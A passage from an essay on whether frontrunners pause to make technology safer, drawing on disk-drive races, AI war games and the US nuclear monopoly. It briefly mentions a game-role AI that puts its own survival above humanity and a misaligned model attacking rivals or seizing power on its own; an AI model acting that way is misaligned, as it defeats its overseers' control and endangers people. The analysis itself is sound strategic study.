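Real companies have much more at stake than laboratory players. Economists have studied the makers of computer disk drives closely because it is unusually easy to see who is racing whom in that industry. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner found that companies trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after accounting for differences in funding and technological opportunity. The pattern was weaker where companies made drives for their own use or where there were many new entrants.

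So the leaders in this industry did slow down, at least compared with the companies chasing them. Igami (2013) offers a commercial explanation, based on data from 1981 to 1998. An established company that launches a new kind of drive loses some sales of its old ones, while a new company has no old sales to lose. Igami estimated that these lost sales explain at least 51% of the difference in timing between the two groups. The established companies held back even though they had lower costs and a strong incentive to launch before their rivals.

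An AI company with a profitable model could have the same reason to delay the next one. But I'm wary of expecting much delay, because customers can often switch quickly to a rival's better model. AI companies also use their own models to build the next ones, so a new model is valuable to them even before they sell it. Lerner's weaker results for companies that made drives for their own use are another reason for caution. And a company that delays a model to protect sales of its current one has no particular reason to spend the extra time on alignment.

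### Intelligence Rising

Unlike the patent-race experiments, war games let the leader choose how much effort to spend on safety. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Teams choose policies and divide their research effort between projects that make AI more capable and projects that make it safer. They can keep their choices secret.

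The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Four games were with groups from AI companies, seven with think tanks or other nonprofits, and seven with university courses. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

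In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of immediate safety concerns.

The companies had usually neglected safety long before that point. Their players spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their research into capability. As they approached the most advanced AI, they hurried to develop the safety technologies they had skipped, or tried to get governments to pay for them. By then they often had no lead to use for safety, because more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn.

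Leaders also had reason to worry about being attacked, because in quite a few games the runner-up attacked to stop the frontrunner from finishing. Often this was a joint cyberattack by the Chinese government and a Chinese company on an American rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a country that was behind started a conflict, fearing that the winner would permanently impose its values on the world.

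This is a problem for the idea of spending a lead on alignment. A leader that succeeds at alignment has a powerful AI that reliably does what the leader wants, which may be what its rival fears. A long pause before deployment would also give the rival more time to attack. The facilitators came to think that an agreement to respect each other's autonomy was critical to a good outcome, because it would give the losing side less reason to fight.

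People playing the Chinese government were a partial exception to the neglect of safety. They tended to prioritize alignment, and when China won the race, players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. This was possibly because Chinese companies in the game usually worked closely with their government, so they had less need to compete with it for control. But the pattern may only reflect how the players imagined China. Of the 35 games held in person, 28 were in Britain or the United States and none were in China.

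### How much should we read into 43 games?

The 43 games are poor evidence that a real leader has almost no chance of slowing down, because the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments stepped in. They also gave each team conditions for victory, and a game has to end. A player who can reach the most advanced AI on the last turn gains little by waiting, since there is no later turn in which to use it. A real company would still exist after waiting six months and could use the AI then.

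The offer to delay also came very late. Teams could have slowed down earlier, and in a few games they agreed to slow development or to develop AI jointly. In those games the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity did not.

The record of the games is fairly thin too. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence depends on their memories. The three facilitators also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

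Still, it is striking that nobody delayed, since many of the players already worried about AI risk and had nothing to lose in real life by delaying. But racing had no real consequences for them either, and people may take risks in a game that they would never take with their own lives. I think the result is good evidence that knowing about the danger doesn't by itself make people stop at the last moment. It is weak evidence about how often a real leader would stop, and even weaker evidence about a leader with a long lead, because the teams so often finished together.

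### Games that begin with a crisis

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 games based on the world of *AI 2027*. According to the project's *About Us* page, past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each game takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players.

The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that is better than any human at programming. China has already stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy. The leader therefore starts with very little security, and plans that assume a comfortable lead fit its situation poorly.

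Most of the games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. The page doesn't report how often the leading company slowed down along the way, and a game could include a pause of several months and still end with superintelligence, as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does. These outcomes are not independent support for *AI 2027*, which drew on more than a dozen of the games.

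Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee quoted earlier, played the AI in one of these games. He explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months. The AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a dice roll at the start determines its values. Adler's roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

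These rules limit what we can learn from the game about a pause. The game represents four months of alignment research as about half an hour of conversation, during which nobody does any research. Whether the pause works depends on the dice and the facilitator. The facilitator also chooses the roles, and a player told to act as a president who fears AI will presumably favour a pause more than one told to beat China. Such games are more useful for seeing how players respond to each other and which moves they overlook than for estimating how likely any outcome is.

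### Two kinds of advice to the same president

A game run by RAND, an American research organisation, shows how much depends on what the people in charge believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game, in which players acted as senior officials recommending a course of action to the US president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

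The players all faced the same situation but wanted different things. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

This result is more encouraging than that of *Intelligence Rising*, because some people in the leader's position did favour spending part of a lead. But they were only giving advice, and did not have to carry it out while a rival caught up. Their advice also depended on how much they thought the lead was worth. Players who believed that building AGI first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

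## Did the United States use its nuclear monopoly to slow down?

Between August 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Unlike players in war games, who have a few hours and nothing real to lose, it faced real stakes and had a four-year lead, which it expected to last longer. It built few bombs at first because scientists had gone home, reactors were wearing out and critical parts were scarce. Officials wanted more bombs than they could get, so the low output doesn't show that they chose to go slowly.

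### The missing German bomb

American leaders first learned in late 1944, before they had a bomb, that they had a safe lead. The Manhattan Project had begun largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and according to HistoryNet they began research on uranium two years before the Americans.

An intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from captured papers that Germany had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb, and had never achieved a chain reaction. The Germans were about where the United States had been in 1940, so the American lead was roughly four years.

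Production rose after this news, which should have slowed the project if fear of losing were all that drove it. The historian Wellerstein (2025) used declassified records to reconstruct how much bomb material the project made in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*. In November 1944 the project was sending about 77 grams of enriched uranium a day to Los Alamos, the weapon laboratory in New Mexico, and by July 1945 it was sending 340 grams a day. Nobody reacted to the news by slowing production, though the increase doesn't mean that anyone reacted by speeding it up, since the plants were already running or under construction.

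On 30 December 1944, about a month after Goudsmit's discovery, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed President Roosevelt on its progress. Roosevelt was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary, according to TIME's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*. The project had begun as a defence against a German bomb, but it was now preparing a weapon that could be used on a country without one. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that this shift from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon was gradual and that many histories miss it.

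The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because Germany had dropped out of the race. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Rotblat later said in *Rotblat Account* that his colleagues' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

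The silence of Rotblat's colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with doubts had trouble finding each other. Officials forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, and security agents had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Still, by late 1944 it was obvious to everybody that Germany would lose, and CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at the laboratory questioned whether to carry on.

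By then the project had other purposes. Rotblat recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were still American allies. A leader that is safe from one rival may therefore keep going because of another. But in 1944 a slower schedule would not have made any important safety work possible, and a delay might have led to more deaths in the war with Japan. The episode shows that a safe lead doesn't automatically slow a project down, but it is much weaker evidence of what a leader would do if going slower would make its own technology safer.

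### Why there were so few bombs

The size of the American stockpile was secret until 1993, when the Secretary of Energy released figures going back to the 1940s. These are the numbers in Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*:

| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |

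Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, such as 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949. The official figures are probably better, since they come from the department that inherited the weapons programme. Both series rise slowly at first and then steeply.

The orders that historians have found suggest that the slow start was not deliberate, because they were to press ahead with production rather than hold back. On 23 August 1945, Groves told the Army's Chief of Staff that he planned to produce "the maximum number of bombs" that economy in running costs and uranium would allow. The historian Gregg Herken cites the document in *Notes for Chapter Eight*, part of the archival notes to his book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

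That September, Groves shut one uranium enrichment plant, put part of another on standby and closed one of the two areas where workers separated plutonium, the other material used in bombs. But Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that a newer, better enrichment plant had made some of this equipment unnecessary. The same plan assigned Los Alamos to build a stockpile. After a brief dip, uranium output rose to about 70 kilograms a month by the spring of 1946, several times the wartime rate.

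The loss of people did more damage. Most of the well-known scientists left Los Alamos in 1945, and living conditions drove out others. When the water supply failed, tank trucks brought water from the Rio Grande, and residents collected it in buckets and pans. In May 1946 the new director, Norris Bradbury, announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for departing employees' journeys home. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, undecided employees quickly made up their minds and the staff stabilised.

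By then the Army had concluded that Los Alamos could no longer keep implosion bombs ready for war. Implosion bombs, the more complex type used at Nagasaki, squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* describes how the Army resorted to making the simpler type used at Hiroshima, even though it wasted a lot of uranium.

The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, were also wearing out. The graphite inside them was expanding and bending the tubes that held the uranium. In March 1946 the Army put one of the three reactors on standby and ran the others at reduced power. Plutonium output fell from about 21 kilograms a month in November 1945 to about 10 kilograms a month one year later. The Army was being cautious in a sense, but it did this to protect future production.

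The Army particularly feared losing its supply of polonium, which the reactors also made. An implosion bomb needed a small amount of polonium to start the chain reaction, and half of any supply decays in 138 days. If the United States had paused all production, many of its existing bombs would have stopped working within months. An AI model's weights don't decay, so a company that pauses at least keeps the model it has.

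At first, the bomb project was probably limited more by a shortage of finished parts and people to assemble them than by a shortage of plutonium and uranium. Wellerstein's figures suggest that by the end of 1946 it had made enough plutonium for about 43 Nagasaki-type bombs and enough enriched uranium for about 17 Hiroshima-type bombs. After what it used in the war and in tests, it had enough left for roughly 55 bombs, but the official stockpile was nine. This comparison is rough, because some material was still being processed or was needed for research, and Wellerstein had to read the plutonium figures off a poor copy of a graph.

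Political delays made things worse. Groves had expected a civilian commission to take over soon after the war, so at first he only tried to "hold the line". Congress didn't create the Atomic Energy Commission until August 1946, and the commission didn't take over until January 1947. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, then waited three months for the Senate to confirm him while some senators accused him of being soft on communism.

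*Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the commissioners found the laboratory at Los Alamos to be a "shell" of the wartime organisation. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory during the war and now chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists, learned that there had been no real exploration of new weapons in the seventeen months since September 1945.

On 3 April 1947 Lilienthal took a report to President Truman. For secrecy, he had left the number of bombs blank and told Truman the figure aloud. It was probably seven, and according to the report, "none of these bombs is assembled". Hewlett and Duncan write that the shock was apparent on Truman's face. He would hardly have been shocked if he had chosen a slow pace. In a separate document, the service secretaries and military chiefs called the supply of bombs inadequate for national security. *The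 Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the armed forces were thought to need about 400.

Hewlett and Duncan were writing the commission's official history, which gave them some reason to stress the mess it had inherited from the Army. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that they had access to classified files but that commission officials could alter their text. But stockpile figures released decades later support their account, showing that the country built only four bombs in 1947.

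The United States was slow mainly because of demobilisation and shortages. The monopoly may have contributed indirectly, since Washington would probably have tried harder to keep its scientists and settle who was in charge if another country had already had the bomb. In that sense the lead did let people relax, as the patent-race models predict, but they went home and argued about politics and did very little extra work on safety.

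The United States sped up its nuclear weapons program while its lead still seemed secure, well before anybody knew of a Soviet bomb. In the spring of 1948, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, it tested bombs with cores that combined plutonium with the more plentiful enriched uranium. Wellerstein quotes an estimate that each contained only 2 to 2.5 kilograms of plutonium, compared with about 6.2 in the Nagasaki bomb. By that estimate, the same amount of plutonium could make two and a half to three times as many bombs. The country began making its first mass-produced model in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

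### Bombs and tests during the Baruch talks

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (March 1946), which Oppenheimer helped write, proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and if one seized a plant, the others would have time to respond.

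In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared the existing American monopoly with the country's position during a transition, after it, and if the plan failed. The report didn't ask for an immediate halt to bomb production. A covering letter from the senior officials on the committee left the timing of any halt to the government.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and arranging controls later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not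 work without Soviet agreement.

The United States kept making plutonium and testing bombs while it negotiated. On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, it exploded a bomb over a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it set off another underwater. From July through December, Hanford made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for eleven more Nagasaki-type bombs.

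The tests slowed the growth of the stockpile. They used about 12 kilograms of scarce plutonium, and Y-12 recounts that Los Alamos was stretched between preparing the test bombs and building weapons for military use, just as many workers were leaving. The United States ran the tests to learn what the bombs would do to ships, so the slowdown wasn't a concession to the Soviet Union.

A halt in bomb production probably would not have saved the talks, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to accept inspectors before he had a bomb of his own. But the American plan asked the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more, and a pause would have made the offer look more sincere. The United States was making so few bombs in 1946 that a pause would have sacrificed little. The main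 practical difficulty would have been maintaining the supply of polonium for the bombs' initiators, since it decays within months.

American officials also disagreed about what the monopoly was for. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading scientific advisers, proposed exchanging scientific information with the Soviet Union as a step towards international control. James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State that month, saw the bomb as an advantage in negotiations. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, noted in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having it "in his pocket" when he met the Soviet foreign minister. An AI frontrunner that hopes to trade its lead for an agreement could face the same dispute, because the lead is useful in bargaining only while the frontrunner still has it.

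### A lead that seemed longer than it was

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from a few years to two decades. Bush and Conant wrote in September 1944 that a capable country could reach America's 1944 position in three or four years. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group advising Truman on the bomb, met with industrialists who had helped build the plants. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee came away convinced that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities. Groves thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed they had little good uranium ore.

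| Forecaster | Date | When the Soviet Union might catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 1948–55 |
| Groves | 1945 | As late as about 1965 |
| CIA | July 1948 and July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. This was close to the early end of the Interim Committee's range and ten months before the CIA's earliest date. Houghton notes that officials had generally expected the test almost four years later. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test on 3 September. The CIA was still circulating its forecast of mid-1953 on 20 September, before all its analysts had heard of the discovery.

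The scientists' early guesses were better than the CIA's later ones. Bush and Conant started from the physics, which good physicists elsewhere also knew, and assumed that others could do what Americans had done. The CIA estimated how much uranium the Soviets could get, with hardly any information from inside the country, and underestimated both their ore supply and their effort. Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given it a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, which its first bomb copied closely.

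Houghton points out that American intelligence had judged the German programme correctly a few years earlier. One likely reason it did better there is that the Alsos team could drive into Strasbourg and read the Germans' files, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. A leader may therefore know most about a rival's progress after beating it, when the information is least useful for deciding whether to slow down.

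Suppose an American official in July 1948 had wanted to stop work on new bombs for two years. The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was five years away, so the pause would have seemed to leave three years to spare. But the Soviet test came fourteen months later, ten months before the pause would have ended.

That would have been less of a disaster than it sounds, because the Soviet test ended the American monopoly but not the American lead. The Soviet Union had used its only bomb in the test, while the United States had well over a hundred and was building more than two a week by the end of 1949. By the usual estimates, the Soviets didn't have that many until the mid-1950s. Washington was frightened by losing its status as the only nuclear power, which it had expected to keep for years.

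Secrecy also kept most of the people who had to vote on nuclear policy from knowing the size of the American stockpile, so they couldn't have judged the country's lead even with perfect information about the Soviet Union. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law creating the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". He said that only the commissioners, high-ranking military men and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

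### The hydrogen bomb

The clearest proposal for American restraint came after the monopoly had ended and concerned the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". This weapon would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Some scientists had been reluctant to work on the hydrogen bomb from the beginning. In August 1945 Oppenheimer asked a War Department official to tell Byrnes that they preferred not to unless the government ordered them to on grounds of national policy. Byrnes was not persuaded, but the project made little progress over the next four years anyway, because Los Alamos barely had enough people for fission bombs and nobody had a workable hydrogen bomb design.

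The General Advisory Committee wanted to speed up this research while the monopoly lasted. At its February 1947 meeting, Enrico Fermi argued that the dangerous international situation made weapons a higher priority than peaceful reactors, and he urged developing a hydrogen bomb. The committee agreed almost unanimously to rebuild Los Alamos and accelerate weapons research, especially on the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan write that most members did so out of duty rather than enthusiasm.

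The committee took a different view at the end of October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, when all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought nobody should ever build it, because it could destroy whole populations and might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon.

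Fermi hadn't completely reversed himself, since research into whether a weapon is possible is different from a crash programme to build it. But contrary to what one might expect, the committee favoured more weapon research when the United States had no nuclear rival and proposed restraint once it had one.

The six members did rely on the American lead in one argument. Even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, they wrote, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply. This is close to the case for spending a lead, because it implies that the country was far enough ahead in atomic bombs that it didn't need to race for the hydrogen bomb. But they weren't proposing to slow down overall, since the committee also recommended making more bomb material and developing smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield.

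In November, Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum setting out the commissioners' views (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three of the five opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb at that point, and two were in favour. The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, doubted that a hostile country would follow an American example of restraint. Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, and when his advisers said yes, he decided there was no choice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

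The Soviet Union had begun its own research by 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of the physicists who worked on it, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for either a trick or stupidity. This suggests that Acheson was right to doubt that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. It doesn't refute the committee's other argument, that the United States could have waited safely. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. A delay of a year or so would probably have left the United States in front, but Truman had no way of knowing this, and he had just seen how bad the forecasts of Soviet progress were.

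### Safety measures, and when they came

Alignment had no real counterpart in the 1940s, because an atomic bomb has no aims and does nothing until somebody sets it off, deliberately or by accident. The closest equivalent was work on preventing accidents and unauthorised use. Some of it took place during the monopoly, but the most demanding technical measures came much later.

| Measure | Date | Relation to the monopoly |
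| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval for dangerous laboratory experiments | August 1946 | During |
| Civilian control of the bombs | January 1947 | During |
| Mass-produced bomb whose core a crew could insert in flight | March 1949 | Five months before the end |
| Nuclear tests to check that an accident wouldn't cause a nuclear explosion | November 1955 | Six years after |
| Order to fit coded locks | June 1962 | Nearly thirteen years after |

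The laboratory rule followed an accident at Los Alamos that killed one scientist and injured several others. They had been working with a critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Groves ordered laboratories to send him a written description of every such experiment and wait for approval.

In March 1947 the rule stopped a research reactor experiment at the laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who helped run the laboratory, was furious. He thought the rule had lapsed, and he complained that his experiment was nothing like the one that had caused the accident. He got approval after two weeks, but Hewlett and Duncan write that the dispute shook his confidence in the laboratory's future. This two-week delay is one of the few cases from the monopoly years in which officials held up nuclear work for safety.

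Civilian control mattered more. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the bombs. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed forces asked to take charge of them. Truman refused, partly because he didn't want an officer deciding when to use one. The commission kept the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the bombs, so a fire or crash during storage or transport could set off the ordinary explosives but not cause a nuclear explosion.

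It is unclear how much of this was due to concern about safety. Early bombs had to be kept in pieces most of the time anyway, because their parts didn't last long once assembled. In April 1947 the entire stockpile was in pieces, which made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely, but the commissioners told Truman that this was one of the "serious weaknesses" they wanted to fix.

The protection didn't last either. In 1951 the military began to receive complete bombs, and by the end of the decade it held most of the stockpile. Designers had also started to seal the core inside the weapon to keep it ready for use. A fire or crash could now threaten a complete bomb, which is largely why safety tests became urgent. In these tests, engineers set off a bomb's ordinary explosives at a single point, as an accident might, to see whether a nuclear explosion followed. The locks, which required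 a code before a weapon would work, went first to weapons stationed with NATO allies, where officials worried about who might gain control of them.

The United States did its most serious nuclear safety engineering in the middle of an arms race. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it shows that a leader doesn't always need a comfortable lead to make its technology safer. But locks and safer explosives did little to slow the growth of the arsenal, which reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, so nobody had to choose between safety and staying ahead. If alignment also slows development very little, which many experts doubt, a leader won't need to give up much of its lead to work on it.

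### How much can the bomb tell us about AI?

A company leading in AI has a stronger reason to be careful than the United States had. An American bomb in storage mainly endangered other countries, so the United States could neglect safety without bearing most of the risk. A misaligned AI could act against the company that built it. If the company's managers believe this, they should be more willing to pause than Truman was.

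Other differences make a pause harder for an AI company. The American monopoly lasted four years, whereas the leading AI companies are usually a few months apart. The United States could let its laboratory decay for two years and still be the only country with the bomb, but an AI company that did this would be far behind. The United States also had less to lose by pausing, because the bomb earned no money and having more bombs didn't help anyone design better ones.

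We should also be careful about counting the monopoly as a leader's refusal to slow down, because before the hydrogen bomb, hardly anyone with influence proposed that the United States make fewer or weaker weapons for safety's sake. The debate was about who should control them. The case is better evidence of how accurately leaders judge their leads, and it is discouraging, because the people in charge misjudged both the size of the US arsenal and how long the monopoly would last.

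### Was leaving the bomb unused a way of spending the lead?

These four years can also be read more favourably. The greatest danger of the nuclear monopoly was arguably that the United States would use it to attack the Soviet Union or force it to accept American terms. Some people wanted this, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Truman never made such a threat. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year. Truman did send bombers to Britain as a signal, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

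On this view, the United States spent its lead well by letting it expire instead of trying to dominate the world. That restraint helped start a habit of not using nuclear weapons, which has lasted since 1945. It was also a real sacrifice if the United States could have dominated the world, since it might never have that chance again.

In the first years of its monopoly, the United States probably wasn't showing much restraint by not attacking the Soviet Union. It had only a handful of unassembled bombs and few aircraft that could carry them, so it could not have defeated the Soviet Union by air, and the Red Army might have overrun western Europe in response. In 1947 the Air Force considered only two of its 55 groups fully effective. American restraint is more impressive in 1948 and 1949, when the stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 and the military had begun to plan seriously for using them.

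Restraint of this kind also differs from what AI companies would need to do, because it did not slow the United States down. The country kept building bombs throughout. An AI frontrunner could similarly promise not to use its models to attack its rivals or seize power, while continuing to make them more capable. That promise would be valuable, since followers in the war game *Intelligence Rising* often attacked because they feared what the winner would do. But it would bind only the people who made it. A misaligned model could still attack rivals or seize power on its own, and the company would need alignment work to prevent that.

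## Have other leaders slowed down while they were ahead?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which is long for a modern technological lead. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that did much to start the debate about dangerous AI, compares six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union thought strategically important. These are the approximate gaps between the first country and the second:

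| Technology | Leader | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that leads typically last a few months to a few years. The six leads here average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and three are three years or more. The two to nine months in Greenblatt's plan C are closer to the three short leads.

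The gaps also depend on definitions, as Bostrom acknowledges. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is the time between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight. The United States didn't put anyone in orbit until ten months after Gagarin. For intercontinental missiles, the definition changes which country led. Bostrom counts from deployment, which puts the United States ahead, but the Soviet Union successfully tested one more than a year before the United States did.

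Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a better guide to AI, because they don't require new factories. In the early 1970s, British government codebreakers already knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. The British were several years ahead, but they couldn't know how long their lead would last, and they made little use of it.

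The longest lead in the table, in missiles with several warheads, gave the United States a good opportunity for restraint. It began deploying them in June 1970, while it was negotiating with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms. Critics wanted to stop first, because such missiles make it more tempting to strike before the other side does. But the American offer would have banned flight tests, which the Soviet Union still needed and the United States had largely finished. The talks produced no ban, and the Soviet Union had such missiles five years after the United States did. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences.

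### Britain and the Dreadnought

In 1905 Britain had the world's largest navy. Its admirals learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships armed mainly with big guns and decided to build one first, as John Abbatiello explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It was faster than other battleships and could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while they could fire four. Germany's first comparable ship entered service 34 months later, in October 1909. The United States finished its first two in early 1910.

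Critics complained that Britain gave up its lead by building the Dreadnought, which made all older battleships obsolete when Britain had far more of them than any other country. But if Britain had waited, another navy would probably have built a similar ship a few years later.

Britain then slowed its shipbuilding slightly. A Liberal government that wanted to spend less on arms came to power in December 1905. Britain had ordered four of the new big ships in its 1905 programme, but ordered only three in each of the next two years and two in 1908. The government also hoped that building less would encourage an arms agreement at the Hague peace conference of 1907. Germany refused to discuss one, and its Navy Bill of 1908 raised its building rate from three big ships a year to four.

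In 1909 the British public panicked, partly because people suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. The government ordered eight ships that year (Ross 2004, *Dreadnought*). When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) gives these figures and reports that clear-headed observers in both countries could see almost at once that Britain had won.

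So the leader did slow down for about three years, mainly to save money, until its rival sped up. Britain's interest in arms talks was also financial. Bönker explains that the British wanted to keep a clear superiority at a lower cost. Germany had little reason to help them do that.

Britain didn't use its lead to make its ships safer either. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 21, but three of its battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,000 men. Many historians blame the crews' habit of stacking explosive charges outside the magazines and leaving the doors open so they could fire faster.

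### The Washington naval treaty

After the First World War, Britain still had a bigger fleet than the United States, but it was deep in debt and had only just ordered four new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States had 15 under construction. If it had finished them, it would probably have had the most powerful fleet in the world by the mid-1920s.

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships the United States was building, along with 15 older ones, if Britain and Japan made comparable cuts. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not build new capital ships for ten years. The United States finished two of its 15 ships, turned two into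 aircraft carriers and scrapped the other 11.

The sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because most of the ships were less than half built and Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest. Hughes was trading away an advantage that the United States might never have gained. In return, Britain accepted an American navy equal to its own for the first time. He also knew how hard he could push Japan, because American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams. They could see that Tokyo would settle for 60% of the American tonnage while its negotiators were still demanding 70%.

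The countries extended the ban in 1930, and it lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had withdrawn. For most of that time the rivals built few capital ships and competed in cruisers instead, which the 1922 treaty didn't limit in number. The treaty slowed the race for almost fifteen years, far longer than Britain's cuts had. The United States wanted to save money and end the rivalry, and no country wanted the time to make battleships safer. The United States also offered to stop only if the others did.

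### The renunciation of biological weapons

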